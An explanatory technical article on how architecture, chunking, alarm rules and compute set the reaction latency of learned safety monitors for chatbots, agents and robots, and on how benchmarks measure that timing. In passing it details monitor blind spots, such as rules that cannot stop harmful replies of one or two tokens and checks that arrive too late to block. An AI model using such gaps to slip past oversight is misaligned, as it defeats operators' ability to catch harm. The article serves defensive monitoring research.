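# How architecture and context design set the reaction latency of learned safety monitors

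## What a learned safety monitor is and where its delay comes from

A learned safety monitor is a machine-learning model that scores the output or activity of another system and can raise an alarm when something looks harmful. Engineers train it on examples, whereas older filters rely on lists of banned words or hand-written rules. These monitors are now used on chatbots, software agents, computer networks and robots. An alarm can only prevent harm that has not happened yet, so a monitor's speed matters as well as its accuracy, which is what people usually ask about. Much of the delay comes from choices the builders made before the monitor went live.

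### Three monitors

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from the user's prompt and everything it has written so far. Most chat services show the tokens as the model writes them. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that runs alongside such a chatbot. It scores each new token for how strongly the token points to a harmful answer. Once enough tokens have scored high, the service cuts the answer off.

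On a computer network, the stream consists of packets, the small units in which machines send data. A flow is the sequence of packets that belongs to one exchange, and an intrusion detector scores flows for signs of an attack. Many detectors first reduce a flow to summary statistics. Panopoulos, Bartsioka and colleagues (2026) point out in *A-THENA* that this requires waiting for a substantial part of the session. Their own detector, meant for small connected devices, uses the raw bytes and can classify a flow from its first packets.

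A robot arm that folds cloth or stacks plates can fail too, and Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026) point out in *RAFAIL* that catching the failure during the attempt lets someone or something stop the arm before it causes damage. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give each camera image a risk score and a second to score where the arm's next planned movements would probably lead. The monitor raises an alarm when either score crosses its limit. In their trials on a real robot, they logged the alarms and let the arm carry on, so the trials measured when a warning came but not how much damage it would have prevented.

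### Scores, errors and lateness

All three monitors produce a score, and a rule has to turn that score into a decision. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest scheme, in which the operator sets a threshold and the alarm goes off the first time the score crosses it. If the stream was safe, this is a false alarm, and it cuts off a good answer. A miss is an unsafe stream that raises no alarm, which leaves the operator with a false sense of security.

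A lower threshold also makes alarms earlier, because a rising score crosses it sooner, but it can cause more false alarms. In one simulated test by Liu and colleagues, the detector Diff-DAgger raised its alarm on average 16% of the way through a failed attempt. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it didn't flag, was 0.531, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Another detector, FIPER, raised its alarm later, at 52% of the way through, but had a balanced accuracy of 0.866.

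Reaction latency is the delay between the onset of a problem and the monitor's action, and exposure is the harmful material released during that delay. The onset is the first token, packet or step at which the problem is present. For text, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) places it at the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe. If an answer restates the question, adds a caution and then gives a dangerous procedure, the onset is where the procedure starts.

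A safety monitor can reach the correct verdict too late to prevent harm. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and moving data. For each unsafe task, it marks the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. If an agent sends personal records to an outsider, a monitor that flags the transfer after the last of these steps is correct but too late to prevent the harm. Lateness is less clear-cut for text, because stopping a harmful recipe halfway may still make it less useful to the reader. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) counts late alarms separately from misses. On 813 unsafe answers, its largest monitor acted before the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases,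 later in 2.5%, and never in 4.9%.

### A 600-token answer

Suppose a chatbot produces a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second. The first 200 tokens are harmless, perhaps an overview and a caution, and everything from token 201 on is harmful. The first harmful token, the onset, arrives 4.02 seconds after the answer begins, and the last token arrives at 12 seconds.

The simplest monitor to attach is a full-context monitor, which gives its verdict after reading the complete answer. If it takes 0.1 seconds to reach a correct verdict and the service shows each token as soon as it is generated, the alarm comes at 12.1 seconds, about 8.1 seconds after the onset. All 400 harmful tokens are already on the user's screen by then. The service can still delete the message, but the user may have read or copied it. A test that scores only whether verdicts are correct would not penalize this delay.

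### Five waits

Those 8.1 seconds come almost entirely from one design choice, the decision to wait for the end. In other monitors the time goes elsewhere. Reaction latency splits into five waits:

| Wait | Main design choice behind it | Natural unit |
|---|---|---|
| For evidence to exist | What the builders trained the monitor to predict, and which signals it reads | Tokens, packets or steps |
| For a chunk to fill | How much input the system collects before it calls the monitor | Tokens, packets or steps |
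| For the alarm rule | How high the scores must be, and how many of them the rule demands | Tokens, packets or steps |
| For the verdict | The size of the monitor, its hardware and its workload | Seconds |
| For the action | What the surrounding application does with an alarm | Seconds |

For a steady stream of text the sum is:

latency in seconds = (evidence + chunk + rule, in tokens) ÷ (tokens per second) + computing time + action time

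The full-context monitor treats the whole answer as one chunk. After the onset, another 399 tokens have to arrive to fill that chunk, which takes 7.98 seconds. Computing adds 0.1 seconds and the action is instant, so the total is 8.08 seconds. The evidence and the alarm rule add no further delay, because everything they need has arrived by the time the chunk is full.

The wait for evidence is the hardest of the five to shorten, because a half-finished sentence often fits several endings. Lenin and colleagues give the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Raising an alarm at those words will cut off some legitimate answers, but waiting for certainty will let part of a procedure through. Kavumba and colleagues trained their monitor to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are, so its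 score can rise before any harmful text exists, and the evidence wait can be negative. However, an alarm before the onset may be either a sound forecast or a false alarm that happened to fall on a harmful answer.

For agents, the difference can amount to several steps. One monitor in *SafetyDrift* (2026) matches keywords in each step, so it can flag a violation only when the agent calls the dangerous tool. It caught 44.7% of violations. A statistical model that tracks how risky the session has become caught 94.7%, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, but also flagged 11.8% of safe sessions. The sample was small, but even the lower end of the 95% interval for the statistical model's detection rate, 83%, is far above the keyword monitor's 44.7%.

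Some early warnings are not based on evidence of failure. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, note that robot tests often end an attempt when it succeeds but let a failing one run to the time limit. Under these rules, anything that raises an alarm after a set time will look like a failure detector. On one task, they replaced the monitor with a clock that had no sensors, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. On a score that also penalizes late alarms, the clock was not significantly better than FIPER on any of the five tasks.

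The second wait comes from calling the monitor once per chunk instead of once per token. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) checks a model's reasoning one step at a time, where a step ends at a separator such as a blank line or at a limit such as 512 tokens. If the running example had no separators, the first check would come at token 512, more than six seconds after the onset. The default interval in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), a settings page for Amazon's Bedrock model service, is much shorter at 50 characters, which is roughly a dozen tokens of English, or a quarter of a second at the example's speed.

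The alarm rule can then add more delay. In their streaming text monitor, Li and colleagues let the operator choose a number *k* and stop the answer only when *k* tokens have scored as harmful. A larger *k* guards against false alarms from a single odd word but delays the stop. The delay is longer than *k* tokens because the training labels mark only content words, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful, so the small words between them do not count towards the total. A strict rule can also make the monitor miss a harmful reply entirely. The multilingual version of the monitor that Lenin and colleagues released requires three high scores in a row, so it cannot stop a harmful reply of one or two tokens.

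Computing time varies widely. The text monitors that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. On a single H100 graphics processor, the English monitor from Lenin and colleagues took 22.2 milliseconds per step for one answer and 23.7 for 64 answers at once. They also report the 64-answer result as 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream. That is a fair measure of the computing time used per token, but the verdict on each answer still takes 23.7 milliseconds.

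The monitor scores one token while the chatbot writes the next, so a short scoring step adds little delay as long as the monitor keeps pace. At 23.7 milliseconds a token, it would fall slightly behind in the running example, scoring about 42 tokens a second while the chatbot writes 50. If it scored tokens strictly one at a time, it would finish scoring token 201 about 0.76 seconds after the chatbot wrote it, and the chatbot would have written another 38 tokens by then. Scoring two tokens in one pass would clear the backlog.

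Monitors that need more computation take far longer. For this reason, Schneider and colleagues used the large vision-language model in their system only to label training data, not in the live loop. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on a monitor that OpenAI built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review its internal coding agents. The monitor delivered its review within 30 minutes of the end of a session, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late to block anything. In their robot audit, Li and colleagues count a computed feature as available only once its processing has finished, not when the camera image arrives.

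The last delay occurs outside the monitor, in the application's response. Lenin and colleagues leave that response to the application, which might end the stream, replace the rest with a safe text, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. Depending on the choice, this can take from milliseconds to hours. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* describes a quick response, in which the stream ends with a stop reason of "refusal" when a classifier intervenes. The response can already contain some text by then, and the developer's code determines what happens to it. The refusal arrives as an ordinary successful response, so an application that checks only for errors will miss it.

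### Tokens and seconds

The chatbot's speed can affect delay in seconds and delay in tokens differently. If the chatbot in the example runs at 100 tokens a second instead of 50, the full-context monitor acts about 4.1 seconds after the onset, about half the earlier delay, but the user still receives all 400 harmful tokens. With a monitor that works during the answer, a faster chatbot lets more harmful tokens through, because 0.1 seconds of computing now allows 10 tokens instead of 5.

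The difference is even greater for network traffic, because packets do not arrive at a steady rate. Panopoulos and colleagues contrast a password-guessing attack that sends a packet every 0.01 seconds with normal traffic that sends one every 2 seconds. A detector that needs ten packets receives the tenth 0.09 seconds after the first in the attack, and 18 seconds after the first in normal traffic. A count of tokens or packets measures how much got through, while a time in seconds measures how long an operator or an automatic defence had to respond. Converting one to the other requires the speed of the stream.

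### The delay a user feels

So far, the chatbot has shown each token immediately. A service can instead hold text back until the monitor clears it. This creates user-facing delay, which is the time a user waits for text the model has already written. This delay affects every user, including the great majority whose answers are harmless, while reaction latency matters only when something has gone wrong.

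If the service in the example holds back the whole answer, the user looks at an empty screen for 12.1 seconds and never sees a harmful token. The monitor is no faster, since it still reacts 8.1 seconds after the onset.

Amazon Bedrock offers both arrangements, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. By default, it holds each piece of the answer until the scan finishes, which delays the text. In the other mode, it sends the pieces immediately and scans them in the background, so a user may see inappropriate content before the scan catches up and blocks the rest.

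Reducing one delay can increase the other. Suppose the service checks the example answer every 20 tokens, and generation pauses for 0.1 seconds at each check. The monitor then acts 0.48 seconds after the onset instead of 8.08, but a harmless answer of the same length takes 15 seconds instead of 12 because generation pauses 30 times. Buffers that hold back only the newest part of the text lessen this tradeoff but don't remove it.

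For agents and robots, the monitor holds back actions. Gu and colleagues' monitor judges each step before the agent carries it out, and can let it proceed, ask a question or stop it. For a robot, the pause has to be short. The robot controller Liu and colleagues used for their timings takes 67 milliseconds to plan its next movements, and their check on the plan adds 14 milliseconds. Diff-DAgger, run on the same controller, takes 776 milliseconds per evaluation, so an arm that waited for the result would stand still for that long before every new set of movements.

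## Measuring how fast a monitor reacts

Researchers mostly evaluate monitors with standard classification metrics. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. None of these metrics depends on when the monitor raises the alarm.

### Two monitors with identical scores

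A hypothetical test has five unsafe agent runs, each 20 steps long. The deadline is the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm.

| Run | Onset | Deadline | Monitor A's alarm | Monitor B's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | none | none |

Both monitors catch four of the five unsafe runs. If each also wrongly flags one of five safe runs, then recall, precision, F1 and accuracy are all 0.80 for both. But A usually reacts within a step of the onset, while B raises its alarms either before anything has gone wrong or at least six steps late.

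The next table shows six timing measures for these runs. In the formulas, *r* is the onset, *d* is the step of the alarm, *h* is the deadline and *n* is the length of the run. All steps contain the same number of tokens.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed delay | mean of (*d* − *r*) over detected runs | 1.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Delay as a fraction of the sequence | mean of *d* ÷ *n* over detected runs | 0.44 | 0.44 |
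| Harmonic mean of earliness and accuracy | 2(1 − *E*) × accuracy ÷ ((1 − *E*) + accuracy), where *E* is the mean fraction read before a decision | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Early intervention rate, *k* = 3 | runs with *r* ≤ *d* ≤ *r* + *k*, divided by detected runs | 0.75 | 0 |
| Tokens saved | mean of (tokens from *d* to the end) ÷ (tokens from *r* to the end), over runs with *d* ≥ *r* | 86% | 44% |
| On time / late / miss | *d* ≤ *h* / *d* > *h* / no alarm | 3 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 1 |

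Three of the six measures are the same for both monitors. B's signed delays are +10, −2, +6 and −8, and the negative ones cancel most of the positive ones. Papers also differ in which sign means a late alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which studies failures of robot arms, subtracts the alarm time from the onset time and divides by the length of the attempt, so a positive number means an early alarm. One detector in its tests had a lag of −0.272 in one setting, so its alarms came, on average, 27% of an attempt's length after the onset.

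Schirmer and colleagues use the second measure, the fraction of the sequence that has passed when the alarm comes. It is easy to compute because it needs no onset label, but it measures from the start of the answer rather than from the onset. A's alarm in run 1 comes exactly at the onset and scores 0.40. B's alarm in run 4 scores 0.20 and looks twice as fast because it comes eight steps before the onset.

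The harmonic mean comes from early classification of time series, such as recognising a household appliance from the first part of its power trace. *TEASER* (Schäfer, 2019) uses it to combine earliness and accuracy, which conflict because waiting for more data usually makes a label more accurate. For the five runs, *E* is 0.55 for both monitors if the missed run counts as decided at step 20. The measure fits safety monitoring poorly. A classifier can identify an appliance early, but a monitor usually can't declare an answer safe until the answer ends, so every safe answer adds a 1 to the average *E*. If nine answers in ten are safe, *E* is at least 0.9, and the harmonic mean can't exceed about 0.18 even for a perfect monitor.

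The early intervention rate and the tokens-saved measure come from *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that write and run code. The early intervention rate gives no credit for premature alarms, so B scores zero. It counts only detected runs in its denominator, but multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all unsafe runs that the monitor caught in time, which is 0.60 for A. The tokens-saved measure is the share of the harmful part of a run that the alarm stopped. It excludes premature alarms, so B's 44% is based on two runs.

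The table follows Kavumba and colleagues in counting any alarm up to the deadline as on time, so B's two on-time alarms count even though both are premature. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of warnings about dangerous actions by household robots, counts premature warnings separately. Its categories are premature, optimal, sub-optimal, irreversible and missed. It also reports the share of a model's alerts that fall between the video frame where the dangerous intention first shows and the frame of the impact.

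### Agent runs with a marked onset

Most of these measures require knowing where the onset is. Felicia and colleagues built 9,429 agent runs for this purpose and marked the onset, which they call the divergence step, in every harmful one. They started from 127 incident patterns drawn from security databases, reports of AI failures and misbehaviour they had seen in working agents. GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote pairs of runs for the same task, one in which the agent does its job and one in which it does something harmful, such as sending credentials to an outsider, beginning at a step that the prompt specifies. Another model checked the labels, and four authors reviewed the disputed runs and a 20% sample of the rest. Their agreement on the onset was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

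One study tested several monitors on 216 runs, half of them harmful, made from incidents kept out of development. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that judged each step before the agent carried it out, caught 95.4% of the harmful runs. A much cheaper pattern matcher with 847 rules caught 86.1%. The language model's early intervention rate within three steps was 0.89, and the pattern matcher's was 0.23. Flagging every run at a random step gives 0.24, so the pattern matcher's timing was no better than chance. Its alarm came five steps before the onset on average, because its rules also match code that appears in ordinary work.

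Felicia and colleagues overstate the case when they describe this gap as invisible to accuracy and F1. The pattern matcher's accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.95 for the language model. It also flagged 77.8% of the clean runs, while the language model flagged 5.6%. An operator who looked at false alarms would have rejected the pattern matcher without any timing measure. In their larger test set, 8.1% of runs are harmful. At that rate, about 60% of the language model's alarms would be real, compared with 9% of the pattern matcher's. Recall did not reveal the problem, and neither did the tokens-saved measure, on which the pattern matcher scored a respectable 78.9% because the calculation excluded its many premature alarms.

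The ordering of the two monitors is more dependable than the exact rates. On a bigger set of 1,278 runs, the language model's early intervention rate was only 0.59, against 0.26 for the pattern matcher, and the language model flagged 36.4% of clean runs. Felicia and colleagues put less weight on those figures because they had used the same incident templates to develop the rules. The early intervention rate also depends on run length. In a run of five steps with the onset at step 2, every alarm from the onset onward falls within three steps and counts as early. On the bigger set, the language model's rate fell from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20, and real agent sessions can be far longer.

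### Good separation, late alarms

Another common metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance. AUROC can't measure how fast a monitor reacts, because it doesn't set the threshold that determines when an alarm is raised.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measured how well detectors separate faulty from normal moments and how long they take to raise an alarm. They trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft, introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through its runs, and tested eight detectors on the records. The detector with the best separation (AUROC 0.874) had learned to predict the craft's next state from its current state and action, and used the prediction error as its score. It was also the slowest, taking 271.9 steps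 on average to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began. A detector that used summary statistics of a recent window had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but took 49.2 steps. When the fault exaggerated the craft's movements, the two detectors had AUROCs of 0.927 and 0.899 but delays of 297 and 27 steps.

The slow detector's delay came from its threshold, which Mittag and colleagues set at the highest score it had given to any held-out normal data. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile instead. Faulty moments scored above normal ones but stayed below the slow detector's threshold until late in the run. A lower threshold would have triggered alarms earlier but produced more false ones. The published delays are good evidence that AUROC can't replace a timing test, but weaker evidence about which detector is inherently slow, because the thresholds weren't equally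 strict.

Speed alone can mislead just as badly. The hardest fault to detect changed the craft's movement only when the main engine fired. The fastest detector on that fault took 145.9 steps and had an AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so its alarms were probably not a response to the fault. Delay is the number of steps from the fault's onset to the first alarm at or after it, regardless of any earlier alarms, so a detector that sounded continuously from the first step would have a delay of zero.

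### Averages without the misses

Many timing averages include only the cases a monitor caught, since a missed case has no alarm time. This favors monitors that miss the hard cases. Suppose there are ten unsafe answers, and the harm becomes clear after 20% of the text in five of them and after 80% in the other five. Monitor X catches only the first five, with an average delay of 20% of the text. Monitor Y catches the first five at the same point as X and the other five at 80%, so its average delay is 50%. Y looks more than twice as slow as X, even though it is never later on any answer.

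This bias complicates a finding by Schirmer and colleagues, who compared simple thresholds, set on labelled examples to limit false alarms, with a more elaborate statistical test. On mathematical reasoning, the elaborate test caught more wrong answers but flagged them much later on average. The additional cases may explain some of this delay, if they were harder and their errors appeared later. But on one of the two sets of harmful text, the simple thresholds caught the most cases and flagged them earlier. Their speed on that set is more convincing because the bias would have made them look slower.

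The early intervention rate has the same weakness. When Felicia and colleagues used other language models as judges instead, OpenAI's o4-mini had a rate of 0.97, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4.1-mini. But o4-mini caught 88% of the harmful runs, while GPT-4.1-mini caught 95%. Multiplying each model's rate by its recall gives about 0.85 for both.

One remedy is to compare two monitors only on the cases that both caught. Another is to assign each miss a delay, as Mittag and colleagues do by recording it at the last step of the run. In the example of X and Y, this changes the averages to 0.6 and 0.5 and puts the better monitor ahead. The assigned delay is arbitrary, though, because it depends on the length of the run. In the spacecraft test a miss counts as a delay of 334 steps, but it would count as 834 if the runs were 500 steps longer, even if the monitor behaved the same way. A median avoids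 this problem as long as the monitor catches more than half of the cases, because the exact delay assigned to the misses then doesn't affect it.

### Premature alarms

A monitor that flags nearly everything will flag most unsafe cases before the deadline. In Gu and colleagues' agent tests, the monitor ShieldAgent failed to intervene by the last preventable step in only 4.7% of unsafe tasks, and AgentDoG in 8.2%, compared with 21.7% for the larger of their own two models and 18.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But ShieldAgent also flagged 65.3% of the safe tasks, and AgentDoG 58.7%, compared with 25.2% for Gu and colleagues' model and 17.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

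Gu and colleagues separate prompt alarms from premature ones by counting back from the last preventable step. Their smaller model first intervened at that step in 29.7% of unsafe tasks, one step before it in 29.4%, two or more steps before it in 19.5%, and too late or never in 21.3%. They treat alarms two or more steps ahead as early rather than timely, because these may stop harmless work. That is a little harsh, since the risk can be visible for several steps before that last step. The first step at which the risk shows, which they also mark, is a better dividing line, because an alarm before it can't rest on evidence of the violation in the run so far.

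When nobody has labeled the step where unsafe behavior begins, safe runs can serve as a comparison. If a monitor flags 40% of safe runs by step 8, it will by chance flag roughly 40% of unsafe runs before an onset at step 8. Only the excess over 40% suggests that the monitor is forecasting unsafe behavior.

Mittag and colleagues apply the same idea to scores by comparing each moment after a fault with the same moment in a normal run. One detector's AUROC dropped from 0.901 to 0.539 under this comparison. Its scores tended to rise towards the end of every run, faulty or not, so the detector had been separating late moments from early ones. The sensor-free clock that performed comparably to real robot failure detectors relied on a similar pattern.

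Even a well-timed alarm is useful only if acting on it improves the outcome. *RESCUE* (2026) tested this for monitors of robots that follow language instructions, using 15 combinations of monitor and test setting. The monitors passed 61 of 75 tests based on five conventional detection and timing criteria. None of the 15 combinations passed a test of whether acting on the alarms was worth more than never intervening, and five passed when compared with random alarms at the same rate. These results depend on the interventions used as well as the monitors, so they don't mean that stopping a robot never helps.

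### Uncertain onsets

Any error in marking the onset of unsafe content carries over into the delay measured from it. When Alibaba's Qwen team tested the streaming version of its Qwen3Guard monitor, annotators often disagreed about which token made an answer unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen, 2025). The team asked them to mark the earliest unsafe sentence instead and discarded the answers on which they still disagreed, leaving 813. In nearly 86% of these, the first token the monitor flagged was in the marked sentence. Discarding the disputed answers makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also removes many of the cases in which harm develops gradually and a monitor would have the most trouble.

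A more serious limitation of the 813 answers as a test of timing is that the marked sentence comes first in 91% of them, as Kavumba and colleagues note, who used these answers for their own monitor's on-time results. Only about 73 answers turn harmful later, so an answer like the one in the running example, with 200 harmless tokens before the harm begins, is rare in this benchmark. All 813 answers are also unsafe, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the first token of every answer would score 100% on time. Kavumba and colleagues guard against this by measuring false alarms on a separate set of safe answers that resemble unsafe ones, where the largest version of their monitor flagged 4.5%. That result makes indiscriminate alarms an unlikely explanation for their on-time results, but it doesn't show how quickly the monitor reacts when harm begins late in an answer.

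Other benchmarks use a model to label onsets. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* uses GPT-5.2 to mark when a robot's attempt starts to fail, and reports that its detector raises alarms slightly before that point. If the labels are slightly late, some of those early alarms are reactions to failures that had already started.

Small labelling errors matter most for measures with a sharp cutoff. In the invented test, monitor A's alarm in run 1 comes at step 8, the labelled onset. If a second annotator placed the onset at step 9, the same alarm would be premature, and A's early intervention rate would drop from 0.75 to 0.50. Researchers can check for this sensitivity by moving every onset a step or two in each direction and recomputing the results.

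### What a timing report needs

At a minimum, a timing report needs the distribution of delays, the number of misses, the number of premature alarms, and the false-alarm rate on safe cases. All four must come from the same threshold and alarm rule. Otherwise a developer could report delays from a sensitive setting and false alarms from a strict one, though no single setting would give both. Comparing two monitors' delays is easier when both are set to the same false-alarm rate.

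Plotting the share of all unsafe cases that the monitor catches within *k* steps of the onset against *k* shows both delays and misses on one curve. Misses stay in the denominator, so the curve levels off below 100%. For the language-model judge on the bigger *StepShield* set, multiplying the early intervention rates by the recall of 62% gives about 21% within one step, 37% within three and 56% within ten. The early intervention rate within ten steps is much higher, at 91%, because it leaves out the misses.

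The same judge was tested on the 216 held-back runs, of which 108 were harmful and 108 clean. It flagged 92 of the harmful runs within three steps of the onset, about 4 later and about 7 too early, and missed 5. Its median delay was zero steps. It also flagged 6 of the clean runs.

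## Classifying the whole output or classifying it as it arrives

The full-context monitor in the 600-token example acted 8.1 seconds after the onset because it ran only after the answer was finished. An operator could call the same monitor earlier, on whatever text has arrived so far, but this takes a lot of compute because such a monitor usually reprocesses the text from the first token at every call. The monitor also tends to be less accurate on partial answers because it was trained on finished ones. A streaming monitor avoids the reprocessing through its architecture and the loss of accuracy through its training.

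### Three architectures

Most current text monitors are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. A step called attention adds information from other tokens to each hidden state. It computes a query, a key and a value from every hidden state, compares a token's query with the other tokens' keys to give each of those tokens a weight, and adds the weighted average of their values to the token's hidden state.

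In an encoder such as ModernBERT, attention runs in both directions, so each token's hidden state reflects the words after it as well as those before. A small classifier then classifies the whole text from the final hidden state of one special token. This works well on finished text, where a later sentence can clarify an earlier one. But each new token changes the hidden states of all the earlier ones, so the encoder has to reprocess the whole text to update the classification.

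A generative classifier is a language model that writes its verdict. Qwen3Guard-Gen, the generative version of Qwen's monitor, receives a safety policy, a list of harm categories, the conversation and some formatting instructions. It then writes three short lines stating whether the answer is safe, controversial or unsafe, which categories of harm it contains, and whether the chatbot refused. Attention in this kind of model is causal, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Even so, the model must read the closing instructions and write the label to produce a verdict, and it must repeat both steps for every prefix. Lenin and colleagues rejected this design for their streaming monitor, HaloGuard 2.0, because writing a label at every token would multiply the computation by the length of the label.

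A token classifier is a causal language model with a small scoring layer, called a head, in place of the layer that writes text. In HaloGuard 2.0 the head computes

*p*ₜ = softmax(*W* *h*ₜ + *b*), taking the entry for "unsafe"

Here *h*ₜ is the final hidden state at token *t*, a list of 1,024 numbers. *W* is a 2 × 1,024 table of learned weights, and *b* is a pair of learned offsets. Together they produce two raw scores, one for safe and one for unsafe, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that add up to 1. Because *h*ₜ depends only on the user's prompt and the answer up to token *t*, the score at token 50 is the same whether the answer stops there or runs to 600 tokens. A single pass over a 600-token answer therefore gives 600 verdicts, one for every prefix, while the other two architectures give one verdict per pass.

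Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen's monitor, is also a token classifier. It scores the user's request at the request's last token, so an application can stop the exchange before the chatbot answers. A separate set of scoring layers then classifies every token of the answer by severity and category of harm.

In live use, tokens arrive one at a time, and a token classifier avoids repeated work by caching each token's keys and values. In a causal model these never change, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. When token 201 arrives, the monitor computes a query, key and value for that token alone in each layer and compares the query with the stored keys. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the previous 200 tokens too. The comparison takes slightly longer as the cache grows, but the rest of the work per token stays the same.

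Lenin and colleagues measured HaloGuard's time per step as 22.6, 22.2 and 22.8 milliseconds at 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens into an answer. Caching only partly explains why the time barely changes. Most of HaloGuard's layers also keep a fixed-size memory instead of one that grows with the text, and for a single answer, most of the time is spent launching work on the graphics processor, whatever the length of the text.

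A monitor can also reuse hidden states the chatbot has already computed. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached a scoring module with 15.6 million parameters, or learned weights, to a chatbot with 8 billion. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the module increased the total time from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, which adds 2.33 milliseconds per answer token. This approach requires access to the chatbot's internal states, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

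### The cost of re-reading

Suppose an answer has *N* tokens and the operator calls a full-context monitor each time another *c* tokens have arrived. The first call reads *c* tokens, the second reads 2*c*, and the last reads all *N*. If *N* is a multiple of *c*, the total is

*c* + 2*c* + … + *N* = *c* × (1 + 2 + … + *N*/*c*) = *N*(*N*/*c* + 1)/2

For a 640-token answer and chunks of 32 tokens, the monitor makes 20 calls and reads 6,720 tokens in total, while a token classifier reads 640. The ratio, (*N*/*c* + 1)/2, is 10.5 here and increases with the length of the answer. For 1,280 tokens it is 20.5, and the monitor reads 26,240 tokens. If the monitor were called after every token of the 640-token answer, it would read 205,120 tokens.

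The formula leaves out the user's prompt and the monitor's instructions, which every call must also include. If these total 512 tokens, the monitor processes 16,960 tokens over the 20 calls, compared with 1,152 for a token classifier.

In the running example, calling the monitor every 20 tokens cuts the reaction latency from 8.08 seconds to 0.48 seconds. Because each call processes the answer again from the start, the monitor processes 9,300 tokens in total for a 600-token answer, 15.5 times as many as in a single pass.

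Qwen measured this difference on its own two monitors. It split answers into 32-token chunks and, after each chunk, ran Qwen3Guard-Gen on the whole answer so far. Qwen3Guard-Stream processed each token once. Qwen3Guard-Stream's total time increased almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while Qwen3Guard-Gen's increased much faster. Qwen reports both as multiples of the time Qwen3Guard-Gen took on its first chunk, so the test shows how the time grows but not how many milliseconds a check takes.

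The test also ran the generative version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, in its least efficient form. This model is causal too, so an operator could cache the conversation and process only the new chunk and the closing instructions at each check. That would avoid most of the reprocessing, though the model would still have to generate a label each time. An encoder can't save work this way, because its hidden states for earlier text change as new text arrives.

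Rereading adds more to the computing load than to the delay of any single verdict, because a graphics processor handles the tokens of a prefix in parallel. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 4-billion-parameter generative monitor that rereads the answer at the end of each sentence or similar chunk. The test answers averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so by the formula the monitor reads about 1,360 tokens per answer, but each call took only 36 milliseconds on average. A chatbot writing 50 tokens a second needs 200 milliseconds for a 10-token chunk, so the monitor would easily keep up with one conversation. The extra reading is more likely to cause delay when one monitor serves many conversations and calls have to queue.

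### Accuracy on unfinished answers

Li and colleagues tested how much accuracy full-context monitors lose on prefixes, and whether different training prevents the loss. Their Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), described earlier, stops an answer once enough tokens have scored as harmful.

To train their monitor, Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers, 12,837 of them harmful. The answers came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and from a version of Llama 3.1 without its safety restrictions. A language model labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless, and the researchers kept an answer only if its sentence labels agreed with its overall label. They then marked the content words in harmful sentences as harmful. The harmful answers average 416 words. About a third of these words are marked, and they are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end.

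FineHarm is probably easier to classify than real traffic. A benign answer stayed in the dataset only if the language model labeled every sentence harmless, which cut the number of benign answers from 29,564 to 16,245. Many of the removed answers were probably borderline cases, such as a medical answer that discusses overdoses, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

Li and colleagues trained ModernBERT and three sizes of Qwen2.5, a causal language model, to classify complete answers. They tested each model on complete answers and on growing prefixes, classifying the text again after every token. SCM used the same Qwen2.5 models but was trained on the word labels as well as the overall ones. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for benign ones.

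| Base model | Trained on complete answers, tested on complete answers | Trained on complete answers, tested on prefixes | SCM, tested on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.44 | 93.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

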